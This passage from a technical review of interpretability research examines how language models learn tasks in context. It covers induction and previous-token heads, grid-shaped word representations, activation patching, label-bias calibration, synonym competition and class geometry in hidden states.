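This seems to conflict with the small effect of induction heads in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, but two differences could explain it. Yang, Cho and Inoue did not exclude the heads that also carry function vectors, which Yin and Steinhardt had found responsible for most of the damage. They also tested only classification, where the answer is nearly always a word already in the prompt. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks required answers that were not in the prompt, and copying helps less with those.

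The relative importance of the two kinds of head also depends on the task. When Yang, Cho and Inoue inserted the summed outputs of recognition heads into prompts without demonstrations, classification accuracy rose to about the level of ordinary prompting. The outputs of learning heads helped less. But when the task was writing a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of labels, the learning heads' outputs produced reviews that a language model rated higher.

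Both kinds of head write into the residual stream, so a patch at the final position after they have acted includes their contributions. Ablation shows where the contents of a subspace come from, but a large drop in performance after removing a head does not by itself mean that the subspace is incomplete. Only heads that write outside the subspace or act after the patched layer can account for the unexplained share.

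### Mechanism or by-product

A subspace can also mirror the structure of a task without the model using it to solve the task. Researchers disagree about whether this happens when a model has to follow a path through an unfamiliar grid.

Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid. They gave models a long random walk in which each word was a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. The models never saw the grid but gradually learned to predict valid next words. When Park and colleagues averaged the internal states for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions of greatest variation, the words formed the grid.

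The grid became clearest shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues interpreted this as "an emergent re-organization of representations that allows the model to perform well". The order of events fits that interpretation, but the clearer grid and the rise in accuracy could also be separate effects of seeing more of the walk.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, an induction circuit can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so this rule always gives a valid answer, and a model can follow it without a map of the grid.

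Arditi tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 16 words on a four-by-four grid and walks of 1,400 words. Accuracy here is the total probability the model assigns to valid next words.

| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% |

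Removing the 32 induction heads left the grid visible in the states, so the grid is clearly not enough for good performance. Removing the 32 previous-token heads disrupted it. Arditi suggests that these heads create the grid by accident. They add information about the previous word to the current one, and the previous word is always a neighbour. Averaged over the walk, the state for a word therefore becomes a mixture of that word and its neighbours:

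ẽᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

A row of four words, A, B, C and D, shows how this produces a spatial layout. Suppose their original vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so every pair is equally similar. After mixing, A becomes A + B, B becomes B + ½A + ½C, C becomes C + ½B + ½D, and D becomes D + C. The dot products of the new A with the new B, C and D are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so similarity now falls with distance along the row. When Arditi applied one round of mixing to random vectors for the 16 words, the same kind of plot showed a clear grid.

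The toy model shows that mixing can create a grid, but not why the grid becomes clear only after many words, when previous-token heads work from the start of a walk. Arditi acknowledges this gap and notes that real heads transform the information they copy, whereas the toy model just adds it. The ablations also can't rule out that the model uses the grid, because removing the previous-token heads damages both the grid and the induction circuit.

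In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome ran a more direct test in the same model, deleting the grid's subspace and leaving the heads in place. The subspace depended on where the words were on the grid, so Ransome kept the arrangement fixed, found the two main directions in each of ten walks, and combined them into three directions that captured 93.3% of their variation. Ransome also removed 32 "copy heads", which appear to be Arditi's previous-token heads.

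| Intervention | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Random three-dimensional subspace deleted | 89.7% |
| Grid subspace deleted | 69.5% |
| 32 copy heads removed | 28% |
| Both copy heads and grid subspace removed | 20% |

Guessing among the 16 words would give 18.8%, so deleting three of 4,096 dimensions removed 28% of the model's advantage over guessing. Ransome concludes that the copy heads help partly through the grid. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the subspace is only a by-product.

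The experiment does not show that the spatial layout itself helps. The three directions are also among those along which the states for the 16 words differ most, and an induction circuit has to tell the words apart to find their earlier occurrences. Deleting the directions could make the words harder to distinguish and so weaken copying, even if the model never uses the layout. The random subspace is again a weak control. A better test would remove three other directions that separate the words equally well but do not arrange them in a grid.

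The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. Removing the 32 copy heads should have removed most of the grid, yet deleting the subspace still lowered performance by 8 percentage points. Either other heads had rebuilt part of the grid, as Ransome suggests, or the subspace holds something else the model needs. Ransome also attributes the loss of geometry in Arditi's experiment to removing induction heads, but only removing the previous-token heads had that effect. The mistake doesn't affect the new measurements, but it makes Arditi's case look weaker than it is, because the grid's survival without induction heads is some of the best evidence that the grid alone does not produce the answers.

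In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that both mechanisms operate in parallel. They mixed walks from two competing graphs and found both layouts in the states at once in perpendicular subspaces. Patching the full state in late layers almost completely transferred the preference for one graph over the other. Adding a vector for the difference between the graphs moved predictions in the intended direction, while control vectors of the same length did not. This is evidence that some direction in the state influences which graph the model follows. The late patches are less informative because they may just copy the next word.

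A model can predict the next word in an ordinary walk by copying, so its accuracy there is a weak test of whether it can use a map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that require applying the layout after the walk has ended. According to Arditi's account of their results, the models encoded the layout but struggled to use it for spatial reasoning. This suggests that the grid subspace does not work as a general map, even if it contributes to predicting the next word.

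## From internal state to answer: calibration, word choice and decoding

A model can represent the task correctly at the patched layer and still give the wrong answer, because several steps lie between that layer and the output. Tang and colleagues suggest that lexical, calibration or decoding factors in these steps contribute to the gap in translation.

### After the patched layer

After a patch at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, one more layer, consisting of attention heads and an MLP, updates the vector at the last position. The model then normalises this vector, the unembedding turns it into logits, and a decoding rule picks a token. Only the attention heads can bring in information from the corrupted demonstrations, because the other steps use only the vector at the last position.

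The 28.0% of the translation gap that remained after a full-state patch must therefore come from later attention, and better decoding would not recover it. Calibration or word choice could help explain only the further loss from patching the subspace alone, although the rest of the state can also affect what later heads attend to.

The last MLP can lower accuracy if it responds to a combination of signals, some of which lie in the complement. Normalisation can also weaken a signal that the patch copied perfectly. Llama models divide a vector by its size before each attention or MLP step and again before the unembedding. In the three-dimensional example from the start, the clean vector (5, 5, 1) and the patched vector (1, 8, 3) both have a component of 7 along the task direction, but their lengths are 7.14 and 8.60. Dividing by length gives a component of 0.98 in the clean run and 0.81 in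 the patched run, so the last layer receives a task signal that is 17% weaker.

The final normalisation can't change the top answer by itself, because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order. It can change the probabilities, which matter if the model samples its answer. A token with probability 0.6 is always chosen when decoding picks the highest logit, but only 60% of the time under sampling. Tang and colleagues scored the top token, so random sampling cannot have caused their gap.

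To lower the recovery rate, an output problem must also affect the patched run more than the clean one. If the scoring rejects a tenth of the right answers in every run, the clean, corrupted and patched accuracies all shrink by a tenth and the recovery rate stays the same. A constant preference for a wrong answer can lower the recovery rate, even if it is equally strong in every run, because it causes errors only where the right answer's margin is small. If the preference subtracts 1 from each margin, a clean margin of 3 falls to 2 and the answer is still right, but a patched margin of 0.5 falls to −0.5 and the answer becomes wrong.

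### A built-in preference for some answers

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced the standard method for correcting such preferences in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They found that the format, choice and order of the demonstrations could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best published results. They traced this instability to a bias towards certain answers, such as those near the end of the prompt or common in the training data.

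Their method, contextual calibration, keeps the demonstrations but replaces the query with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then find all the labels equally likely. Suppose it gives label A a probability of 0.7 and label B a probability of 0.3, and for a real query it gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing each probability by its content-free value gives

0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333

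and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.39 for A and 0.61 for B. The answer changes from A to B, because the query made A less likely than it was with no query at all.

The correction subtracts a constant from the logit margin. The content-free input favours A by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and the real query favours A by 0.41, so the corrected margin is −0.44. With two labels, the bias is a single number, so moving every state by a fixed amount along one direction would remove it.

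The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that *Calibrate Before Use* reports for the largest GPT-3 model before and after calibration. In AGNews the model identifies the topic of a news story, in TREC the type of answer a question requires, and in CB whether a statement follows from a text.

| Demonstrations | AGNews | TREC | CB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 / 73.9 | 47.4 / 57.4 | 30.4 / 48.2 |
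| 1 | 62.1 / 77.1 | 57.7 / 75.7 | 50.9 / 51.8 |
| 4 | 61.0 / 85.9 | 60.2 / 69.7 | 45.2 / 60.7 |
| 8 | 79.1 / 84.3 | 45.6 / 66.9 | 59.6 / 65.0 |

On TREC, uncalibrated accuracy fell by 14.6 points between four and eight demonstrations, while calibrated accuracy fell by 2.8. Most of the uncalibrated drop therefore came from a shift in the preference among labels, not from a failure to infer the task from a longer prompt. On RTE, which also tests whether one text follows from another, calibration made almost no difference with zero or one demonstration.

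The correction doesn't always help, since "N/A" may have associations of its own. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) tested the correction on the multilingual model BLOOM with eight demonstrations. Average accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.4%, but the whole improvement came from one dataset, where accuracy rose from 48.9% to 73.9%. On another, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 75.8%.

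This bias could matter for patching because shuffling the answers in the demonstrations can change which ones come last. The clean and corrupted runs may then be biased towards different answers for reasons unrelated to the task, and a subspace patch could leave the corrupted run's bias in place. But these accuracies are for GPT-3 and BLOOM, which are old models, so they don't show how strong label bias is in current ones. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 find that newer models still lose information between the internal state and the answer, but neither separates label bias from other causes of this loss.

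### Synonyms and first tokens

A model can also be marked wrong because it puts probability on a different wording of the right answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions. If the listed answer is "computer", some of the model's probability may go to "PC", which means the same but is not an option. Probabilities sum to 1, so this leaves less for "computer", and a wrong option can receive a higher probability.

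The same can happen in translation. Suppose a model has to translate "car" into French and the answer key lists only "voiture". After a patch, the model gives these probabilities:

| Word | Language | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| voiture | French | 0.35 |
| automobile | French | 0.25 |
| coche | Spanish | 0.40 |

The model gives two correct French translations a combined probability of 0.60, but its top answer is the Spanish word "coche". Adding "automobile" to the answer key would not change the top answer. French comes first only if the scoring adds the probabilities of the two French words. If "automobile" had a probability of 0.45 and the other French word 0.15, "automobile" would be the top answer, and adding it to the key would be enough.

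*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition by adding up what the synonyms take from each option:

competition = Σ [P(all synonyms of the option) − P(the option itself)]

For the options "voiture" and "coche", this is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, because the table lists no synonym for "coche". The paper also gives a condition under which competition cannot change the winner, which is that all strings outside the options have less total probability than the difference between the two leading options. Here the outside probability is 0.25 and the difference is 0.05, so reassigning the outside probability could change the winner. If the options had 0.60 and 0.30, the remaining 0.10 could not close the gap of 0.30.

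Holtzman and colleagues did not list synonyms. They divided an option's probability given the question by its probability in a general context for the same task:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | task context without the question)

This resembles contextual calibration and penalises options that are likely regardless of the question. Holtzman and colleagues report consistent gains over calibrated and uncalibrated scores for all GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, but those tests had no demonstrations. Demonstrations show what kind of wording to use, so they probably reduce the competition. A patch that restores the task but not the preferred wording could bring some of it back.

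Scoring only the first token of an answer causes both false positives and false negatives. In French, "potato" is "pomme de terre" and "apple" is "pomme". If "pomme" is one token, a model that answers "pomme" when asked to translate "potato" gets full credit. A model that answers "l'eau" ("the water") instead of "eau" gets no credit, because its answer begins with the article.

Tang and colleagues kept only single-token translations, so words split into several tokens can't explain their translation gap. They also removed ambiguous words, which should have reduced synonyms but may not have eliminated them. A patched run could still produce a valid French word that isn't in the dictionary entry, and it would be scored as wrong, just as a Spanish word would be. Names of places and languages have fewer synonyms than ordinary nouns, which is one reason to expect this problem to be smaller for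 the factual questions.

### Distinct classes in the wrong direction

Calibration and synonyms concern the output scores. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier step, whether the internal states differ along the directions that the unembedding uses. It studies classification with single-token labels and distinguishes two properties of the states at the last position. Separability measures how well the best single direction divides the states of queries with different labels. Alignment measures how closely that direction matches the difference between the labels' rows in the unembedding.

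For two labels A and B, let S(u) be the share of queries that a unit vector u classifies correctly, if u·h ≥ 0 means A and u·h < 0 means B. Let S* be the highest value over all directions. Yang and colleagues prove that

accuracy ≤ S*

The model reaches this limit if no other word in the vocabulary outscores both labels and if the best direction is parallel to the difference between the two rows. The limit holds because the sign of (u_A − u_B)·h determines whether the model chooses A or B, u_A − u_B is one of the directions already included in S*, and answers outside the two labels can only lower accuracy.

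Poor alignment and label bias are different problems, although both can make a model fail on separable states. Suppose the row for A is (1, 0) and the row for B is (−1, 0), so the model answers A whenever the first coordinate is positive. The table gives two invented sets of states.

| Right label | Misaligned states | Biased states |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (5, 0) |
| A | (−1, 2) | (4, 0) |
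| B | (1, −2) | (2, 0) |
| B | (−1, −3) | (1, 0) |

The model gets half the answers right in each case. Subtracting 3 from the first coordinate makes every biased answer correct, and contextual calibration is meant to make this kind of correction. No shift of the first coordinate helps the misaligned states, because that coordinate is 1 for one query of each label and −1 for the other. The second coordinate separates the two labels, but a later layer would have to rotate that difference into the first coordinate before the unembedding could use it.

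Yang and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion weights, on six classification datasets. They estimated separability by training a logistic classifier on half of the states and measuring its accuracy on the other half. Most of their reported results are for Llama2-70B with eight demonstrations.

Separability was almost the same with and without demonstrations, although accuracy differed by about 80 percentage points. Positive and negative film reviews already produced distinguishable states before the model had any examples. The demonstrations improved alignment instead. Increasing their number from 4 to 24 raised alignment but left separability nearly unchanged. Choosing demonstrations similar to the query also raised accuracy by improving alignment. When arbitrary symbols such as "@" and "#" replaced the labels, alignment improved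 much less in the later layers and accuracy fell.

An answer counted as correct only if it was the top token in the whole vocabulary. A model that chose at random among the valid labels would average about 39% accuracy on these six datasets. Accuracy without demonstrations was close to zero, so the model must usually have given a word that was not a label. Nearly half of the 80-point accuracy difference could therefore come from the model answering with label words, without any improvement in choosing between them.

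Separability rose in the early layers, and alignment rose sharply once separability levelled off. In the film-review task, the directions along which the states varied most corresponded to irrelevant words at layer 20, but at layer 21 "negative" was the second most probable word for one of them. The last few layers partly reversed the trend. They removed some of the label-related variation and brought back unrelated material, and the accuracy of reading out the label directly dropped slightly. A state near the end of the network can therefore favour the right label more clearly than the final state does.

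Different attention heads support the two properties. Yang and colleagues set the outputs of 10% of the heads to zero at a time and measured the effect:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Main effect on the states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | None |
| Random heads | 79.13% | Negligible |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11% | Lower separability |
| Induction heads | 2.50% | Lower alignment |

Without the induction heads, a logistic classifier could still tell the classes apart, but the model produced the right label only 2.50% of the time. That is far below the accuracy of choosing randomly among the labels, so most of its answers must have been other words. This agrees with Yang, Cho and Inoue's finding that induction heads mainly help a model recognise which labels are possible.

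Yang and colleagues also tested a subspace directly. They kept only the average state and the ten directions along which the states varied most, then applied the unembedding. In layers soon after the rise in alignment, this raised accuracy by more than 10%. Directions outside the subspace were therefore interfering with the answer, much as the complement lowered accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B. But the experiment skips all the remaining layers, and in an ordinary run those layers may remove the interference.

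These results show that a model can answer incorrectly even when the classes can be read from its internal state. They don't show that misalignment causes the unexplained share in a patching experiment, because Yang and colleagues did not compare a subspace patch with a full-state patch. They also estimate separability with a standard logistic classifier, which can shift its threshold and ignores all words except the labels. The unembedding does neither, so the difference between the classifier's accuracy and the model's includes the effects of label bias and competing words as well as misalignment.

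### Lower error without better probabilities

"Calibration" has another meaning in statistics, where a model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. *In-context classification*, a theoretical study from October 2026, shows that a model can make fewer errors without becoming better calibrated in this sense. It analyses linear attention with a softmax output on two-label tasks, where each label is random with a probability that depends on a hidden task direction.

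For long prompts and many training prompts, the study derives the distribution of the model's logit R:

R = s·G + √V·N

G is the query's component along the true task direction, N is independent noise, and both have a standard normal distribution. The true logit is βG, where β determines how predictable the labels are. The factor s is the signal strength in the model's output. The variance V has two parts. One shrinks as the prompt gets longer, and the other arises because training on a limited number of prompts leaves the learned weights stronger in some directions than in others.

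The error rate depends only on the ratio s/√V, because multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change any answer. The probabilities do depend on the scale. For illustration, let β = 1 and compare two models when each has a logit of 2, and so gives label 1 a probability of 88%:

| | s | V | Error rate | Actual frequency of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | about 38% | about 86% |
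| Model 2 | 1.5 | 1 | about 36% | about 70% |

Model 2 makes fewer errors, but its probabilities are much too confident. In the theory, training on more prompts reduces the noise but can shift the model from underconfidence to overconfidence, or the reverse. Longer prompts at test time always reduce the error, but only because linear attention averages over the demonstrations in the prompt. In experiments, ordinary softmax attention behaved similarly in some ways but did not match the formulas.

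The scale of the logits can't explain lost accuracy in a patching experiment that scores only the top answer. But it could change a recovery rate based on probabilities, because a patch that restores the right answer but not the logit scale of the clean run would appear to recover too much or too little. The noise in R is more relevant to accuracy because it can reverse an answer. The theory leaves out label bias, since its logit has no constant term. Reversing the sign of a query therefore reverses the sign of the logit, and the model cannot favour one label across all queries.

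### Class geometry as examples accumulate

Even when its answer is restricted to the label words, a model may not use all the class information it has. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion weights. They labelled sentences 0 or 1 according to which side of a plane the model's own representation of the sentence fell on. The plane was perpendicular either to a direction that matched the dataset's original labels or to one of the principal components, directions ordered by how much the representations vary along them.

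Each prompt contained 500 sentences, and the model predicted the label of each from those before it. Accuracy rose fastest when the labels followed the original categories or one of the first eight principal components. It rose slowly for the 32nd component and beyond, even though the rule was just as simple geometrically. A distinction is harder to learn from examples when it lies along a direction in which the model's internal state varies little.

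Xiong and colleagues also tracked the shape of the two classes in the final layer. As examples accumulated in the easier tasks, each class became more compact and varied in fewer dimensions, so the two were easier to separate. Across models, tasks and numbers of examples, accuracy had these correlations with the geometry:

| Measure | Eight models, one dataset | One model, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
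| Capacity (ease of separating the classes with a plane) | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Dimension of each class | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| Radius of each class | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Distance between classes relative to their spread | 0.71 | 0.34 |

The correlations are weaker across datasets, and Xiong and colleagues did not intervene on the states, so more examples could improve both accuracy and the geometry without one causing the other. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost no change in separability as demonstrations were added. Their datasets had familiar categories that were already separable in the states from the start, whereas Xiong and colleagues used mostly arbitrary divisions that a model has to infer.

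Xiong and colleagues gave simple learning algorithms the models' final-layer representations and the same sequence of labels the models saw. An algorithm that assigns each new sentence to the class whose average representation is nearest best predicted the models' answers, including their mistakes. More flexible linear learners got more answers right than the models did, so the representations contained class information that the models didn't use.

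Synonyms cannot account for this loss, because Xiong and colleagues compared only the logits of "0" and "1". They also ran every sequence with the labels swapped, so a constant preference for "1" could not be mistaken for learning, though it could still cause errors. Part of the loss may arise before the unembedding, because the representations were averages over the tokens of a sentence, and some of their information may never have reached the position where the model gives its answer.

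### Rescoring the patched runs

None of these studies measures how much of a patching gap comes from calibration, word choice or decoding. The work on label bias and synonyms did not use patching, and the two geometric studies did not calculate a recovery rate.

An experimenter could measure how much the recovery rate depends on the scoring rule by saving the logits of the clean, corrupted, subspace-patched and full-state-patched runs and rescoring them under different rules. The patches would stay the same, so any change in the recovery rate would come from the scoring.

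Correcting for label bias requires a separate content-free query for each kind of run. The subspace patch requires running "N/A" after both the clean and the corrupted demonstrations, then patching the subspace between those two runs. Using the clean run's bias for every kind of run would miss a label preference that the patch left in the subspace's complement. For translation, a fixed set of candidate words would be safer than the whole vocabulary, because dividing by the tiny probabilities of rare words could rank those words first.

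To allow for synonyms, the experimenter would list the accepted words for each meaning before seeing the results. Because of cases like "voiture", it would be best to report both whether the top answer is on the list and which meaning has the highest total probability. The Spanish alternatives need equally complete lists, or the scoring would favour French.

Whole answers are more difficult because a patch at the last position of the prompt directly affects only the first token. While the model writes the rest, its attention heads can still attend to the corrupted demonstrations. Li and colleagues also found that some later words depend on instructions that arrive after the answer has begun. Patching the matching position before each further token would reduce this problem, and comparing results with and without these patches would show how much of the loss comes from later attention.

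The clean and corrupted runs need the same rescoring as the patched ones. The table adds two possible outcomes to the earlier illustration.

| Scoring | Clean | Corrupted | Subspace patch | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 30% | 65% | 70% |
| New rule, outcome 1 | 82% | 32% | 77% | 90% |
| New rule, outcome 2 | 88% | 33% | 71.5% | 70% |

In outcome 1, the new rule removes two thirds of the unexplained share, so most of the gap came from scoring or output preferences. In outcome 2, accuracy rises in every run but the recovery rate doesn't change, so the old rule was too strict, but equally so for every run. The gap would then have to come from the complement's contribution to the task or from later attention.
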